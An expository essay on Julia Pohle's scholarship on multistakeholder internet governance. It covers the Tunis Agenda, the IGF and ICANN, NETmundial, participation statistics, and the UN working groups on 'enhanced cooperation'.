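# Julia Pohle's research on multistakeholder internet governance and its limits

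## What is multistakeholder internet governance, and how has Julia Pohle studied it?

Multistakeholder internet governance means discussing or deciding internet policy in settings that include governments, companies, civil society organisations (campaign groups, charities, associations of users) and the engineers and academics who know the network. Julia Pohle, a communication scholar in Berlin, has studied these settings since 2014, looking at who takes part and what their discussions produce. More recently she has studied the turn to digital sovereignty, the claim that a state, group or person should be able to control or shape the digital systems they depend on.

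### Two models and one domain name

Intergovernmental governance, which diplomats also call multilateral, is the older way of handling questions that cross borders. Musiani and Pohle (2014), in *NETmundial*, describe it as a model in which only governments have the right to make public policy, for instance by cooperating through the United Nations. Pohle (2016), in *Multistakeholder governance processes as production sites*, borrows a definition of the multistakeholder alternative as governance settings that bring "representatives from multiple groups" into discussions and decision-making.

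That second definition is loose because it doesn't specify how many people each group sends, who picks them, or whether they decide anything. Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation, quotes a stricter one, under which affected parties who want to take part in decisions can do so and no single interest can "unilaterally capture control". A body dominated by one company would meet the looser definition but not the stricter one, and much of the dispute over internet governance is about this difference. Multistakeholderism is the view that multistakeholder governance is the right way to govern the internet, though one can study the practice without holding that view.

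The difference between the models is easier to see in a question internet policymakers once had to settle: whether to allow web addresses ending in .xxx for pornographic sites. The question was partly technical, because a new ending has to work on every computer in the world, but it also involved morals, trademarks, free speech and money.

Under the intergovernmental model, the question would go to a conference of states, perhaps at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Diplomats and ministry officials would negotiate a text. A domain company or a free speech group could lobby them, or join a national delegation if its government agreed, but it would have no vote. Each state would then choose whether to sign. When the ITU held a conference in December 2012 to renegotiate its outdated telecommunication regulations, the United States, Britain,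 Sweden and Japan were among the countries that refused to sign the final agreement. As Musiani and Pohle recount, these countries objected to a non-binding resolution that could be read as inviting the ITU to take a larger part in governing the internet.

Under the multistakeholder model, the question goes to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), as it did for .xxx. Hermes treats the case as a touchstone for ICANN in a legal study of how cyberspace is regulated. The firm that wants to run the new ending can argue its case there, and so can rival domain companies, trademark owners, engineers and groups that represent users. Governments advise ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee, but ICANN's board makes the decision. The board approved .xxx in 2011 although several governments opposed it.

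A firm with no vote at the ITU can therefore help shape the result at ICANN, where a state that could refuse to sign an ITU agreement can only give advice. The United States also had a special position at ICANN for a long time, so other governments might understandably prefer the ITU's arrangement.

There are other models besides these two. Some early internet pioneers wanted engineers and academics to run the network with no outside control, and others wanted to privatise its management with almost no public oversight. Musiani and Pohle point out that both ideas influenced how the internet was technically run more than the intergovernmental approach did, which is unusual in telecommunications, where states had long been in charge.

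### The summit in Geneva and Tunis

The argument about who should govern the internet began before ICANN was founded in 1998 and first peaked at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. According to the ITU, governments could not agree on internet governance in Geneva, so they took it up again in Tunis, along with the question of who would pay for communication technology in poorer countries.

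The agreed text, the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), contains a working definition of internet governance as the shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that governments, the private sector and civil society develop and apply, "in their respective roles", and that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The phrase about roles matters because the next paragraph of the agenda assigns them. Authority over public policy for the internet is "the sovereign right of States". Companies have an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society also has an important role, "especially at community level". Intergovernmental organisations help with coordination, and international organisations work on technical standards and related policies. Academics and engineers are recognised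 for their contribution within these groups but have no separate role.

Taken alone, that paragraph describes something close to the intergovernmental model, with other groups helping. But elsewhere in the Tunis Agenda the same governments call for a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels", and they credit the existing arrangements, in which the private sector leads day-to-day operations, with making the internet robust. Delegates with opposing aims could therefore each cite a paragraph that supported them.

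The governments treated domain names similarly. Every country has its own ending, such as .de for Germany or .ke for Kenya, and they agreed that no country should be involved in decisions about another's. For generic endings such as .xxx, they recognised only a need for stronger cooperation among stakeholders on public policy. This left open who should make the final decision in a case like .xxx.

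The Tunis summit produced two processes, the Internet Governance Forum and "enhanced cooperation". The second was an undefined term for how governments should carry out their role in international internet policy "on an equal footing". A UN working group on the subject, the WGEC, later spent a year discussing what the term meant without reaching agreement.

### A forum for talk and a body that runs things

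The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual UN meeting at which all the stakeholder groups discuss internet policy. Under the Tunis Agenda, its tasks include discussing public policy issues, spreading information and good practice, strengthening developing countries' role, and drawing attention to new problems. It has no oversight function, its process is non-binding, and it has no role in the internet's day-to-day operation. One ambiguous line in the mandate allows the Forum to make recommendations "where appropriate". Pohle notes that people have always disagreed about exactly what the mandate covers, though the general understanding is that the IGF should not negotiate policy texts.

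The Forum first met in Athens in 2006. It began on a trial basis, with a review due within five years. In December 2025, at the end of its twenty-year review of the summit (WSIS+20), the UN General Assembly made the Forum permanent, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. The next meeting will take place in Nairobi and online from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the APC (2026), an international network of civil society groups.

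ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, has a different kind of job. It coordinates the distribution of the numerical addresses behind website names, as well as the master list of name endings, such as .com, and the operator responsible for each. Computers can find websites by name only because they all rely on this same list. With two rival lists, the same name could lead to two different sites. Almost nobody can reach a site whose ending isn't on ICANN's list, so its decisions take effect without any treaty.

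This is also why control over ICANN became a diplomatic issue. When the organisation began, the US Department of Commerce directly oversaw its technical decisions through a memorandum of understanding, while other governments had only seats on the advisory committee. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this oversight, and it did so in 2016.

ICANN and the IGF have very different powers, though Musiani and Pohle name them together as institutions that challenge the exclusive role of governments, and people on all sides of the debate speak of "the multistakeholder model" as if the two were the same sort of thing. The IGF could have held a workshop on the .xxx question, but ICANN could grant the applicant the domain, and after some years it did. ICANN also attends the IGF as one participant among many. For Nairobi it has planned discussions on new domain endings and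 on multilingual access to the internet, as reported in CircleID's *ICANN Outlines Internet Governance Agenda for IGF 2026*. A criticism that holds for one institution, such as that it only talks, may therefore be quite wrong about the other.

### Pohle's route into the subject

Pohle took a master's degree in cultural studies, philosophy and computer science at Humboldt-Universität in Berlin. She worked at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the UN organisation for education, science and culture, and then at SMIT, a media and technology research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), where she wrote her doctorate. In *Information for All?*, Pohle (2016) reconstructs how UNESCO arrived at its position on the "information society" between 1990 and 2003, the year of the Geneva summit. She follows a series of conferences on information ethics, the creation of a new intergovernmental programme,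 and the drafting of a recommendation on multilingualism and access to cyberspace.

Pohle's first long study of how policy talk works was of UNESCO, an intergovernmental organisation with more than 190 member states, where many non-governmental organisations have consultative status. She interviewed seventeen people, twelve of them current or former UNESCO staff, and coded more than 200 documents. Many of the files were less than twenty years old and still closed, so she needed special permission to read them. Some turned up in abandoned cupboards after the communication department had moved offices, and early emails survived where someone had printed them. Because the interviewees were recalling events from twelve to more than twenty years earlier, she used their accounts only where a second person or the documents confirmed them.

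Pohle combined two methods that matter for her later work. Argumentative discourse analysis, which the political scientist Maarten Hajer developed, treats policymaking as a contest between accounts of a problem. In actor-network theory, which she takes mainly from the sociologist Bruno Latour, the researcher follows whatever visibly affects a process, including documents and rules of procedure, without assuming beforehand who is powerful.

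Pohle concludes that small-scale dynamics and conflicts between ideas influenced UNESCO's position far more than abstract interests or overarching power structures did. She accepts that structural power exists, but she set out to test whether she could describe the process without appealing to it. A study designed that way is poorly suited to finding that power was decisive. The archive is good evidence that it mattered who drafted a text and who argued with whom, but weaker evidence that the interests of large states mattered little.

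Pohle's post at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, a large research institute, began in April 2015, according to the VUB. She worked in its research group "Politics of Digitalization" and later led it. *Digital Autonomy with Julia Pohle* (2026), published by the Berlin digital conference re:publica, still described her as the group's head in February 2026. Her current titles are deputy director of the Centre Marc Bloch and project lead at the WZB, according to Internet Policy Review's profile of her and re:publica's programme for May 2026. The Centre Marc Bloch is a Franco-German institute in Berlin for the humanities and social sciences, and a director and two deputies share its scientific leadership, according to one of its job advertisements (Centre Marc Bloch, 2026). Her WZB project, ClaimSov, concerns digital sovereignty and has partners in Paris and Montréal.

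She has also taken part in internet governance herself. An earlier profile in Internet Policy Review, a journal she has helped edit since 2020, lists her on the steering committee of the German IGF, a national offshoot of the UN forum. When the committee formed in 2016, it included people from government, business, civil society, academia and the technical community, according to the Berlin think tank GPPi (2016). She has also been active in the Global Internet Governance Academic Network (GigaNet), which lists her on its 2022 programme committee. GigaNet holds its annual symposium the day before the IGF opens, so many of the scholars who study the Forum also attend it. In October 2023, she advised the German parliament's digital committee on international digital policy in a written statement.

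Academics are one of the recognised groups in these processes, so when Pohle writes about who gets to participate, she is writing partly about her own group. This puts her closer to the people whose arguments she analyses than a neutral observer would be, but it is no reason to discount what she says.

The first two of Pohle's main texts on the subject, a 2014 article with Francesca Musiani and a 2015 piece, deal with representation and power. The 2014 article appeared a few weeks before NETmundial, a multistakeholder meeting in São Paulo. Her 2016 article, from the same year as her published thesis, is about how multistakeholder processes produce meaning. *Digital sovereignty* (Pohle and Thiel, 2020) began her later work on sovereignty. Her texts from 2022 to 2024, including an article with Mauro Santaniello, are about sovereignty and the global digital order.

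## Who is left out, and who holds power?

In their March 2014 article, Musiani and Pohle argue that it is misleading to describe the conflict over internet governance as a "Digital Cold War". Commentators began using the phrase after several governments refused to sign the ITU's revised regulations in December 2012. The Economist used it that month, and Neelie Kroes, a vice-president of the European Commission, used it in a speech soon afterwards. In this account, one bloc of countries wanted a free internet that all stakeholders governed together, while the other wanted national sovereignty over it, which would bring censorship and surveillance.

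They accept that most non-democratic states favour the intergovernmental model, but so do a number of developing countries and emerging democracies, for a different reason. These countries have little or no influence in the existing institutions and see a forum of governments as the most efficient way to gain some. The Cold War label groups them with the states that practise censorship. It also makes the defenders of the status quo look better by hiding their economic, military and geopolitical interests.

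### A compromise and its obstacles

Musiani and Pohle think that many governments and the advocates of multistakeholderism both misunderstand it. The governments overlook that it is already a compromise between state control, self-regulation by engineers and outright privatisation. Its advocates call it a middle ground but don't admit how little existing institutions resemble the ideal. Musiani and Pohle argue that letting in more kinds of participant doesn't necessarily bring in more views, and that in several instances it increases the overrepresentation of rich Western countries "in all stakeholder groups".

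Adding seats for companies and civil society can increase rich countries' share of the seats. At a hypothetical conference of ten countries, two of them rich, with one seat for each government, the rich countries hold 20% of the seats. The conference then adds ten seats for companies and ten for civil society, open to whoever can afford to come. If participants from the two rich countries fill six of each, those countries hold 14 of the 30 seats, or 47%. Musiani and Pohle write that developing countries often lack the independent civil society networks and strong companies that could fill such seats.

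Musiani and Pohle identify three obstacles to a better version of the model. The Tunis Agenda assigned public policy to states and technical operation to companies, although the two are hard to separate, as the .xxx case showed. This division put governments at the top of a hierarchy they had never headed. Musiani and Pohle adopt internet governance scholar Milton Mueller's description of the division as an "ugly and unworkable compromise".

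The same summit created the IGF without any ability to make decisions. According to the article, this only postponed the question of where to make them, while conferences and committees multiplied. The DNS Research Federation, which studies the domain name system, however, considers it one of the Forum's strengths that people can talk candidly without negotiating outcomes.

The remaining obstacle was US oversight of ICANN's core technical functions, known as the IANA functions. Musiani and Pohle call it "almost hypocritical" that the United States rejected other governments' claims to more influence while holding this oversight role.

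When that oversight ended in 2016, no intergovernmental body took over, because the US Department of Commerce had ruled out handing the task to a group of governments. In *Legitimacy, Power, and Inequalities in the Multistakeholder Internet Governance*, Palladino and Santaniello (2021) examined who took part in designing the new arrangement, how fair the procedure was and how well the result worked. They warn that multistakeholderism can become rhetoric that legitimises existing inequalities of power. Oppermann (2023), reviewing the book, reports that they found Western companies and domain registries overwhelmingly present and civil society a "very marginal voice". The Western predominance that Musiani and Pohle complained of thus outlasted the privilege of one government. Santaniello later wrote with Pohle, so the two accounts are not wholly separate, though the book rests on its own analysis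 of the transition.

Despite their criticism, Musiani and Pohle do not recommend going back to governments alone in their 2014 article. They say in its closing pages that a purely intergovernmental system would ignore the internet's history and its many stakeholders. They also blame the United Nations for putting off decisions about its 2015 review of the summit. Some countries feared that the review would produce a new intergovernmental agreement, and others that it would merely confirm the status quo. Musiani and Pohle argue that those who benefit from the current system cannot go on excluding everyone else, especially developing countries, which often have only their government to represent them. They warn that the global internet may otherwise break up into national and regional ones.

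The article's point about governments is probably its strongest and most awkward. If a country has no companies or campaign groups that can afford to attend, giving governments less weight gives that country less of a voice. But some of those governments silence groups that might otherwise attend, and the article doesn't say who should speak for people whose governments do this.

### What happened at NETmundial

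Brazil hosted NETmundial in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown that the US National Security Agency targeted the phone of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and she had called for new principles for the internet. In *Extracting lessons from NETmundial*, Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt (2016) reconstructed the meeting from its records, interviews and a survey of participants. They wrote the study for APC, which had administered travel money for civil society participants.

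The organisers collected 188 written contributions and turned them into a draft, which drew 1,370 comments from 280 contributors. In the hall, speakers queued at four microphones: one for civil society, one for business, one for engineers and academics, and one for governments and international organisations. Turns rotated among the four queues and the remote participants, and each speaker had at most two minutes. In the evening, small groups revised the text on a screen while observers watched. On the second day, the meeting adopted a statement of principles and a roadmap by acclamation.

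No multistakeholder meeting had agreed on such a text before. But shortly before the final session, a high-level committee changed the draft, and powerful participants got much of what they wanted. The US government had some text on mass surveillance removed, although surveillance had prompted the meeting. ICANN weakened a passage about separating its policy work from the IANA functions. Brazil asked for a reference to stakeholders' respective roles and responsibilities, which brought back the Tunis language that Musiani and Pohle had criticised a month earlier.

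Russia, India and Cuba criticised the result from the floor. Musiani and Pohle had predicted that supporters of the intergovernmental model wouldn't accept the outcome of a meeting built on the multistakeholder model. ARTICLE 19, a free speech organisation, also objected on behalf of several civil society participants, which Musiani and Pohle hadn't predicted.

The attendance figures fit their complaint about representation fairly well. Brown and colleagues count 1,229 participants from 97 countries. Governments supplied 38.5% of them, more than twice the share of any other group, and 26 of the 31 speakers at the opening ceremony. Brazil and the United States sent the most people. Of the next 19 countries, nine belonged to the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes Canada and Australia, and only one was African. A travel fund opened about three weeks before the meeting, and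 applicants heard back so late that many looked for money elsewhere or gave up. In the survey, 88% of respondents said the organising committees had strengthened multistakeholder participation, but only 27% thought the drafting committees represented the groups equally.

### The quarrel over the NETmundial Initiative

Seven months later, ICANN and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee launched a body with a similar name, the NETmundial Initiative. It was hosted by the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. The Initiative promised to apply the São Paulo principles. It planned a coordination council with 20 members and five permanent seats, chosen from the top down, and critics called it a "Security Council of the Internet".

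Pohle (2015), in *Multistakeholderism Unmasked*, reports objections to the Initiative from civil society and the technical community. Critics said its founders had set it up without the openness and consultation that the São Paulo principles demanded. They also feared that it would weaken the IGF, and some suspected that ICANN wanted to extend its reach from names and numbers to internet policy. ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, replied that the Initiative would complement the IGF. Pohle was most interested in the objection to the World Economic Forum, which knows how to bring big business and governments together but has little experience of grassroots decision-making. Many critics saw its involvement as an attempt by economic and political elites to secure a central role. The Internet Society, an association close to the engineers, and the JustNet Coalition declined to take part in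 the Initiative or endorse it.

These are the critics' claims, and Pohle doesn't establish that any such plan existed. She records that after the protests the founders moved away from permanent seats and let stakeholder groups appoint their own representatives. She thinks the Initiative's political impact was marginal. Before this quarrel, the main dispute had been between supporters of governments and supporters of multistakeholderism. Now people who had stood together against intergovernmental control were arguing with each other about power. Pohle welcomed the argument because it exposed an imbalance that some of them seemed eager to keep, and she hoped it would lead to a more honest multistakeholderism.

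The 2014 article's claim about Western overrepresentation relies on earlier studies by other scholars, not on its own count of participants. The 2015 commentary repeats the claim almost word for word and adds no new figures.

### Does a wider invitation bring in more Westerners?

The largest count of IGF participants corrects some common beliefs about who attends, but it cannot settle who is left out or who holds power. Tjahja, Meyer and Shahin (2021), in *Who do you think you are?*, took the public lists of in-person attendees from 2006 to 2019, removed duplicates, standardised the names of organisations, and assigned each organisation to one or more stakeholder groups according to its purpose. The draft they presented to GigaNet and the version published in 2022 both count 18,968 different people from 7,326 organisations. The draft also counts 26,935 attendances by these people. About a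 third were from civil society, just under a quarter from government and an eighth from business.

In a typical year, more than 60% of IGF participants were attending for the first time. Participants did not always fit the official categories. Nearly all those who registered as government officials met the researchers' definition of government, but only 36% of those who registered as technical community met the definition for that group. Some people represented several organisations at once, and others changed groups between meetings.

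Tjahja and colleagues suggest that their figures may cast doubt on the "Western-centric" reputation of internet governance, since attendance and return visits didn't jump when the Forum met in Europe. This evidence is weak because many Europeans may also attend meetings held elsewhere, such as in Brazil. The researchers hadn't finished coding where the organisations came from when they wrote the draft.

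van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses (2021), in *Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism*, do have regional data, from the IGF's registration records for the same years. The records have gaps, and they don't consistently distinguish where people were born from where they live. Still, the pattern is clear enough: the host country's region sends more people, even though the total hardly depends on location. The least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest, supplied only about 5% of participants from 2015 onwards. They made up about a quarter of UN member states at the time, so they would have had about a quarter of the votes at an intergovernmental conference.

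The two most recent IGF meetings, in Riyadh in December 2024 and in Lillestrøm, Norway, in June 2025, show how much influence the host has.

| Share of participants | Riyadh 2024 | Lillestrøm 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others Group | 16% | 50% |
| Asia-Pacific (includes Saudi Arabia) | 50% | 16% |
| Africa | 11% | 14% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2% | 9% |
| Governments | 48% | 27% |
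| Civil society | 12% | 32% |
| Private sector | 25% | 19% |

The Norwegian column comes from the IGF's chart of all participants. The accompanying text instead gives 63% for the Western group and 35% for governments, possibly because those figures cover only people on site, but the changes it reports since Riyadh match the chart. On either figure, the Western group's share of participants was far above its share of UN member states, about 15%. In Riyadh, the two shares were roughly equal.

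Pohle's claim is about what happens when other stakeholders join governments, so comparing stakeholder groups is a better test than comparing regional totals. The Norwegian data allow a rough comparison. The IGF reports that over 70% of participants came from developed countries, and it gives a stakeholder breakdown for both developed and developing countries. If the share was exactly 70%, about 77% of civil society participants came from developed countries, compared with 74% of government participants and 50% of business participants. Civil society was therefore barely more skewed towards developed countries than government was, and business was much less so. These figures cover one meeting in a rich host country, and "developed" is not the same as "Western". The government group at the IGF also differs from a UN vote, since Norway could send dozens of officials and a poor country none.

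So the attendance data support a weaker claim than Pohle's. Open invitations leave the poorest countries badly underrepresented, but they don't always produce a Western majority, and who attends depends heavily on where the meeting is held. Pohle limits her claim to "several instances", so the Riyadh meeting doesn't contradict it. Participation has also broadened somewhat. The DNS Research Federation reports that more than 160 countries have taken part in the IGF since 2019, and that local hubs for remote participants have helped people from poorer regions to join.

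People who attend the IGF do not necessarily influence it. Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses studied four mailing lists that the IGF uses between its annual meetings. They found that current or former IGF staff had sent 47% of the messages and that most subscribers wrote rarely or never. The study of the 2016 transition at ICANN, where decisions are binding, supports Pohle better than any evidence from the IGF.

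### What insiders think, and Hofmann's reply

Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, surveyed 467 people who take part in ICANN to test whether those who see inequality in the institution have less faith in it. Large majorities saw substantial inequalities of influence, above all between countries and between languages, and many found them troubling. Women and participants from the Global South tended to see larger gaps. Concern about inequality was not associated with a lower opinion of ICANN's right to govern, except when it was about inequality between countries and regions, which is the kind Pohle writes about.

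Another article on ICANN, *Legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, found similar average levels of perceived legitimacy across regions and stakeholder groups. Digital Watch's *Inclusion and legitimacy in multistakeholderism at ICANN* reports that over 70% of those surveyed thought it important for ICANN to give all stakeholders a chance to participate, while 50% felt that it did so. These results are somewhat reassuring for ICANN, but the surveys sampled people who were already involved, so they missed those who could never afford to attend or who left in frustration.

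Jeanette Hofmann, who co-chaired NETmundial for the academic community, views the gap between ideal and practice differently. Hofmann (2016), in *Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance*, calls the multistakeholder concept a fiction, by which she means a shared story about global representation, democratic policymaking and better results that its believers try to make come true. Hofmann (2020), in *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative*, describes the effort this takes. IGF participants keep renegotiating who belongs to which group. At ICANN, the most formal policy process has at least 15 steps, with rounds of public comment, and the board, advised by staff, still makes the final decision. Participants respond by fighting for more accountability rather than giving up on the model.

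Hofmann cites the 2014 article for its point about the middle ground, but she is not answering Pohle directly. They agree that practice falls well short of the ideal. Pohle uses this gap to criticize those who present the existing system as the ideal. Hofmann expects any political ideal to fall short and is more interested in how believing in it changes what people do. The NETmundial Initiative supports her view, since its founders backed down over the permanent seats after critics held them to the principles they professed.

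That answers the suggestion that talk of inclusion is only a cover for power. But a promise of inclusion helps mainly those who are present to invoke it, and does much less for the countries that are missing. The least developed countries' share of the IGF stayed near 5% despite years of calls to raise it. Hofmann also reports an argument by the scholars Shawn Powers and Michael Jablonski that the pressure to take part leaves less room for independent criticism of the results. On that point she is closer to Pohle than to the defenders of the multistakeholder model.

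## What does a multistakeholder process produce when it reaches no agreement?

In her 2016 article, Pohle argues that multistakeholder bodies are "production sites", where participants develop shared ways of describing a problem, form alliances and change the terms of later discussion, even if they never agree on a text. She wrote the article partly to answer the common criticism that these bodies are talking shops. Her example is the first UN Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC), which never settled what "enhanced cooperation", a phrase from the Tunis Agenda, meant. The group is a hard case for her argument because it had a definite task and did not complete it.

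### Two methods and a phrase from Tunis

The article combines much the same methods as her UNESCO thesis. Interpretative policy analysis, which includes Hajer's approach, starts from the idea that how people describe a problem shapes the solutions they consider. Officials who describe spam as a crime, for instance, will look to the police for a solution, while those who describe it as a barrier to trade will look to trade negotiators. Researchers in this tradition study how people argue more than the wording of the final document. They use "discourse" to mean a set of ideas and definitions that turns something into a policy problem and suggests how to solve it.

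In actor-network theory, anything that visibly affects the process counts as an actor, even a rule or a document. A rule that gives observers ten minutes to speak changes who speaks, and a researcher who listed only the people in the room would miss that. Pohle thinks researchers can combine actor-network theory with interpretative analysis, although the two don't fit together perfectly. Interpretative analysts give language priority and often see larger power structures expressed in it, while actor-network theorists give language no special weight and recognise power only where it leaves a trace.

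She takes three terms from actor-network theory:

- **Translation** is the persuading, bargaining and scheming by which people win others over to their description of an issue. It has succeeded when those others start promoting the description themselves.
- **Inscription** means fixing the result in something durable, such as a text or a procedure.
- A **mediator** is something people pass around, such as a document or a phrase, that changes the meaning it was supposed to carry. Nobody can reliably predict what will come out of it from what went in.

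"Enhanced cooperation" illustrates all three. The phrase comes from European Union law, where it refers to groups of states integrating at different speeds. Its inscription took place in 2005, when negotiators wrote it into the Tunis Agenda of the World Summit on the Information Society because they could not agree on what governments should do in internet governance. Under paragraph 69, enhanced cooperation is meant to let governments carry out their role in international internet policy, but not in day-to-day technical matters. Under paragraph 71, the process "will involve all stakeholders in their respective roles" and had to start by March 2006.

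Supporters of a new UN body for the internet could therefore cite paragraph 69, while opponents could cite paragraph 71. The European Commission (2006) thought the summit had adopted the EU's position that governments should deal with the main questions of public policy and stay out of daily operations. Some governments read "enhanced cooperation" as a promise of more intergovernmental decision-making, while other participants used it to argue for a stronger multistakeholder approach. Each side tried to win others over to its reading, which is translation in Pohle's sense. The phrase was a mediator because people drew opposite demands from it. Pohle quotes Markus Kummer, who ran the IGF's secretariat in its early years, on its "creative ambiguity". The ambiguity allowed everyone to sign in Tunis but postponed the argument.

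### Forty-two members and 500 pages

After several other attempts to settle the matter, the UN General Assembly asked in December 2012 for a working group to recommend how to put enhanced cooperation fully into practice. The chair of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development set it up the following year. Digital Watch's *CSTD WG on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)* gives the official composition: 22 governments (four from each UN regional group, plus the two countries that had hosted the summit) and five members each from business, civil society, the technical and academic community, and international organisations, for a total of 42. The group met four times in Geneva between May 2013 and May 2014.

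Pohle reports that only a few of the governments on the membership list attended or spoke in a way that affected the discussion. The most active were the United States, Sweden, Nigeria, Japan, Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia and India. An expert sent from the capital could do more than a Geneva diplomat who covered many subjects. At its first meeting, the group decided to admit observers and gave them the last ten minutes of each session. Observers also drafted statements, wrote working documents and approached members outside the official meetings.

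The WGEC then invited public comments through a survey and received 69 responses, more than 500 pages of text. It had no time to sort them during its meetings, so it handed the work to a correspondence group. All WGEC members belonged to this group automatically, and anyone who answered a public call for interest could join, but most members took no part in its work. Joy Liddicoat and Phil Rushton, both WGEC members, officially chaired it, but two civil society observers, Lea Kaspar and Samantha Dickinson, did most of the sorting. They reduced the responses to a manageable number of items by deciding which comments belonged together and under what heading. Anyone who wanted to use the survey then depended on their categories. Actor-network theorists call this position an "obligatory passage point", and it gave the two observers more influence than many of the WGEC's member governments.

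But nothing obliged members to use the sorted responses when they drafted recommendations. Some did, while others ignored them and wrote in whatever suited their own or their government's agenda. These members took away much of the role the group had given outsiders by asking for their views. This is the most valuable finding in the case study, since a count of seats or speakers would not reveal it. It also adds to the argument about representation, because it shows that a consultation open to everyone can still have little effect if nobody has to respond to what people send in.

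### Three coalitions and no recommendations

To explain why the group failed, Pohle uses Hajer's idea of a discourse coalition, whose members describe a problem in the same way over a longer period but need not coordinate their actions or share interests. She finds at least three in the WGEC. In one, the Saudi delegate and some people from civil society said that enhanced cooperation had not begun, because governments still had no official structure for making internet policy together. At the other extreme, the delegates of Japan and Finland, along with people from the technical community and others from civil society, said that enhanced cooperation already existed in multistakeholder bodies such as the IGF. Between them, Brazil's delegates and the APC representative said that there had been some progress but more was needed.

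Pohle concludes that positions did not simply follow stakeholder categories. Her examples show that governments disagreed among themselves, as did civil society groups, but she names no company or business association in any of the coalitions, so the examples don't show whether business was divided too. It may not have been. At a meeting of the second WGEC three years later, according to Digital Watch's *CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2017), industry representatives sided with most developed countries in defending the existing arrangements, while many developing countries and some civil society groups opposed them.

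The group's own survey covered whether enhanced cooperation had been implemented, and the three positions roughly match the possible answers (not at all, partly, fully). Grouping people by their answers makes the coalitions easy to identify, but it doesn't explain why people answered as they did.

Members at the two extremes would not compromise, and the group could not agree on what "enhanced cooperation" or "equal footing" meant. Hill (2014) reports in *UN Internet Governance Discussion* that the third meeting, in February 2014, was supposed to be the last, but members scheduled another. When that meeting ended on 2 May, they were still arguing about the respective roles of stakeholders, equal participation for women and the word "fully". They submitted no recommendations. Pohle mainly blames the incompatible positions, but also the group's fixed set-up, which ended its work before any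 balance of power could form.

### What counts as an achievement?

Pohle thinks it would be unfair to call all of the group's work a failure. Members had positive discussions about alternatives to the UN mechanism for internet governance that some governments wanted. One was a platform, possibly under the UN commission, through which governments could share information and resources. She quotes Liddicoat's view that opposed positions had in places given way to "a more inclusive acknowledgement of diverse views". Pohle calls this a discursive achievement and says that the second WGEC, whose appointment the commission announced in May 2016, can build on it.

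The evidence for this is thin. Liddicoat was a member of the group, so she was judging her own work. The information about the platform comes from an interview with Anja Kovacs, an observer who had helped propose recommendations on policy mechanisms at the third meeting, as she describes in *Recommendations to the third meeting of the UN CSTD Working Group*. Pohle also points out that the second group was told to consider the earlier work, and she reads this as an acknowledgement that the first had achieved something. But an instruction to consider earlier work is not necessarily praise, and the General Assembly wrote this one in its 2015 review of the summit, in a paragraph that begins by noting the "divergent views" of member states.

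A better example is a spreadsheet, which Pohle does not discuss. At its second meeting, the WGEC began listing international internet policy issues, the bodies and agreements that dealt with each, and the gaps between them. The correspondence group continued the list, and after the WGEC ended, the UN's Economic and Social Council recommended that the staff of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development carry on the work. The commission's *Mapping of international Internet public policy issues* (2015) describes the resulting database of more than 680 mechanisms under 41 issues. The staff assessed whether each mechanism was meant to discuss, decide or implement policy, and how far outsiders could take part. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that commented on the draft report. The database outlasted the group, and anyone could check or correct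 it, but it did not settle the members' dispute over whether the gaps called for a new UN body.

Pohle's defence has a more general problem. If any change in how people talk counts as a product, a working group can hardly fail, since people who argue for a year will nearly always learn something about each other's views. She claims only that her approach can answer the charge of unproductiveness "in some instances", but she doesn't say what would count against it. Her hope for the second group suggests a reasonable test, which is whether later participants could start from what earlier ones had worked out or had to repeat the argument.

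### The second attempt

The second WGEC had the same composition as the first, with 22 governments and 20 other members. Its chair was Benedicto Fonseca Filho, an ambassador from Brazil, a country whose delegates Pohle had placed in the middle coalition. The group met five times between September 2016 and January 2018. According to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018), members began by asking what the main characteristics of enhanced cooperation were, and what they should recommend in light of the first group's work and the Tunis Agenda. They received 37 contributions.

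APC reports that the British delegation had suggested looking first for basic principles that everyone could accept. The second meeting roughly followed this suggestion. Participants identified characteristics such as being transparent, inclusive and responsive to innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Report for the second meeting of the CSTD Working Group* (2017). Nobody had to give anything up to endorse these. At the third meeting, participants discussed whether the world needed a new institution for internet policy, and they divided as they had before.

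At the last meeting, the chair asked for guidance on that question and on whether to expand the role of existing UN bodies. After long formal and informal discussions, the group gave up on making recommendations. The chair said that "the complexity and political sensitivity of the topic" had prevented agreement, using the same words as the first group's chair in 2014.

The second group's members and observers referred extensively to the first group's work, and a compilation of their proposals had a section on following it up. But they repeated the argument about the nature, purpose and scope of enhanced cooperation, and still disagreed. Lack of time seems a less important explanation, because the second group had 16 months and five meetings, compared with 12 months and four meetings for the first. Judged by what Pohle hoped for, the discursive achievement did not last.

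The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, concluded that the second WGEC had ended "without accomplishing anything". The chair, however, pointed out that the proposals and transcripts were all online and might be useful for "future similar efforts". Pohle defended the first WGEC in a similar way.

In the UN General Assembly's December 2025 *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, governments reaffirmed the Tunis provisions on enhanced cooperation and recalled the second group's work, but they did not define the term or ask for a third group. According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, some governments had tried during the negotiations to bring the idea into the IGF through a governmental track that would negotiate recommendations. The final text is a compromise that asks the IGF to work on a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take part.

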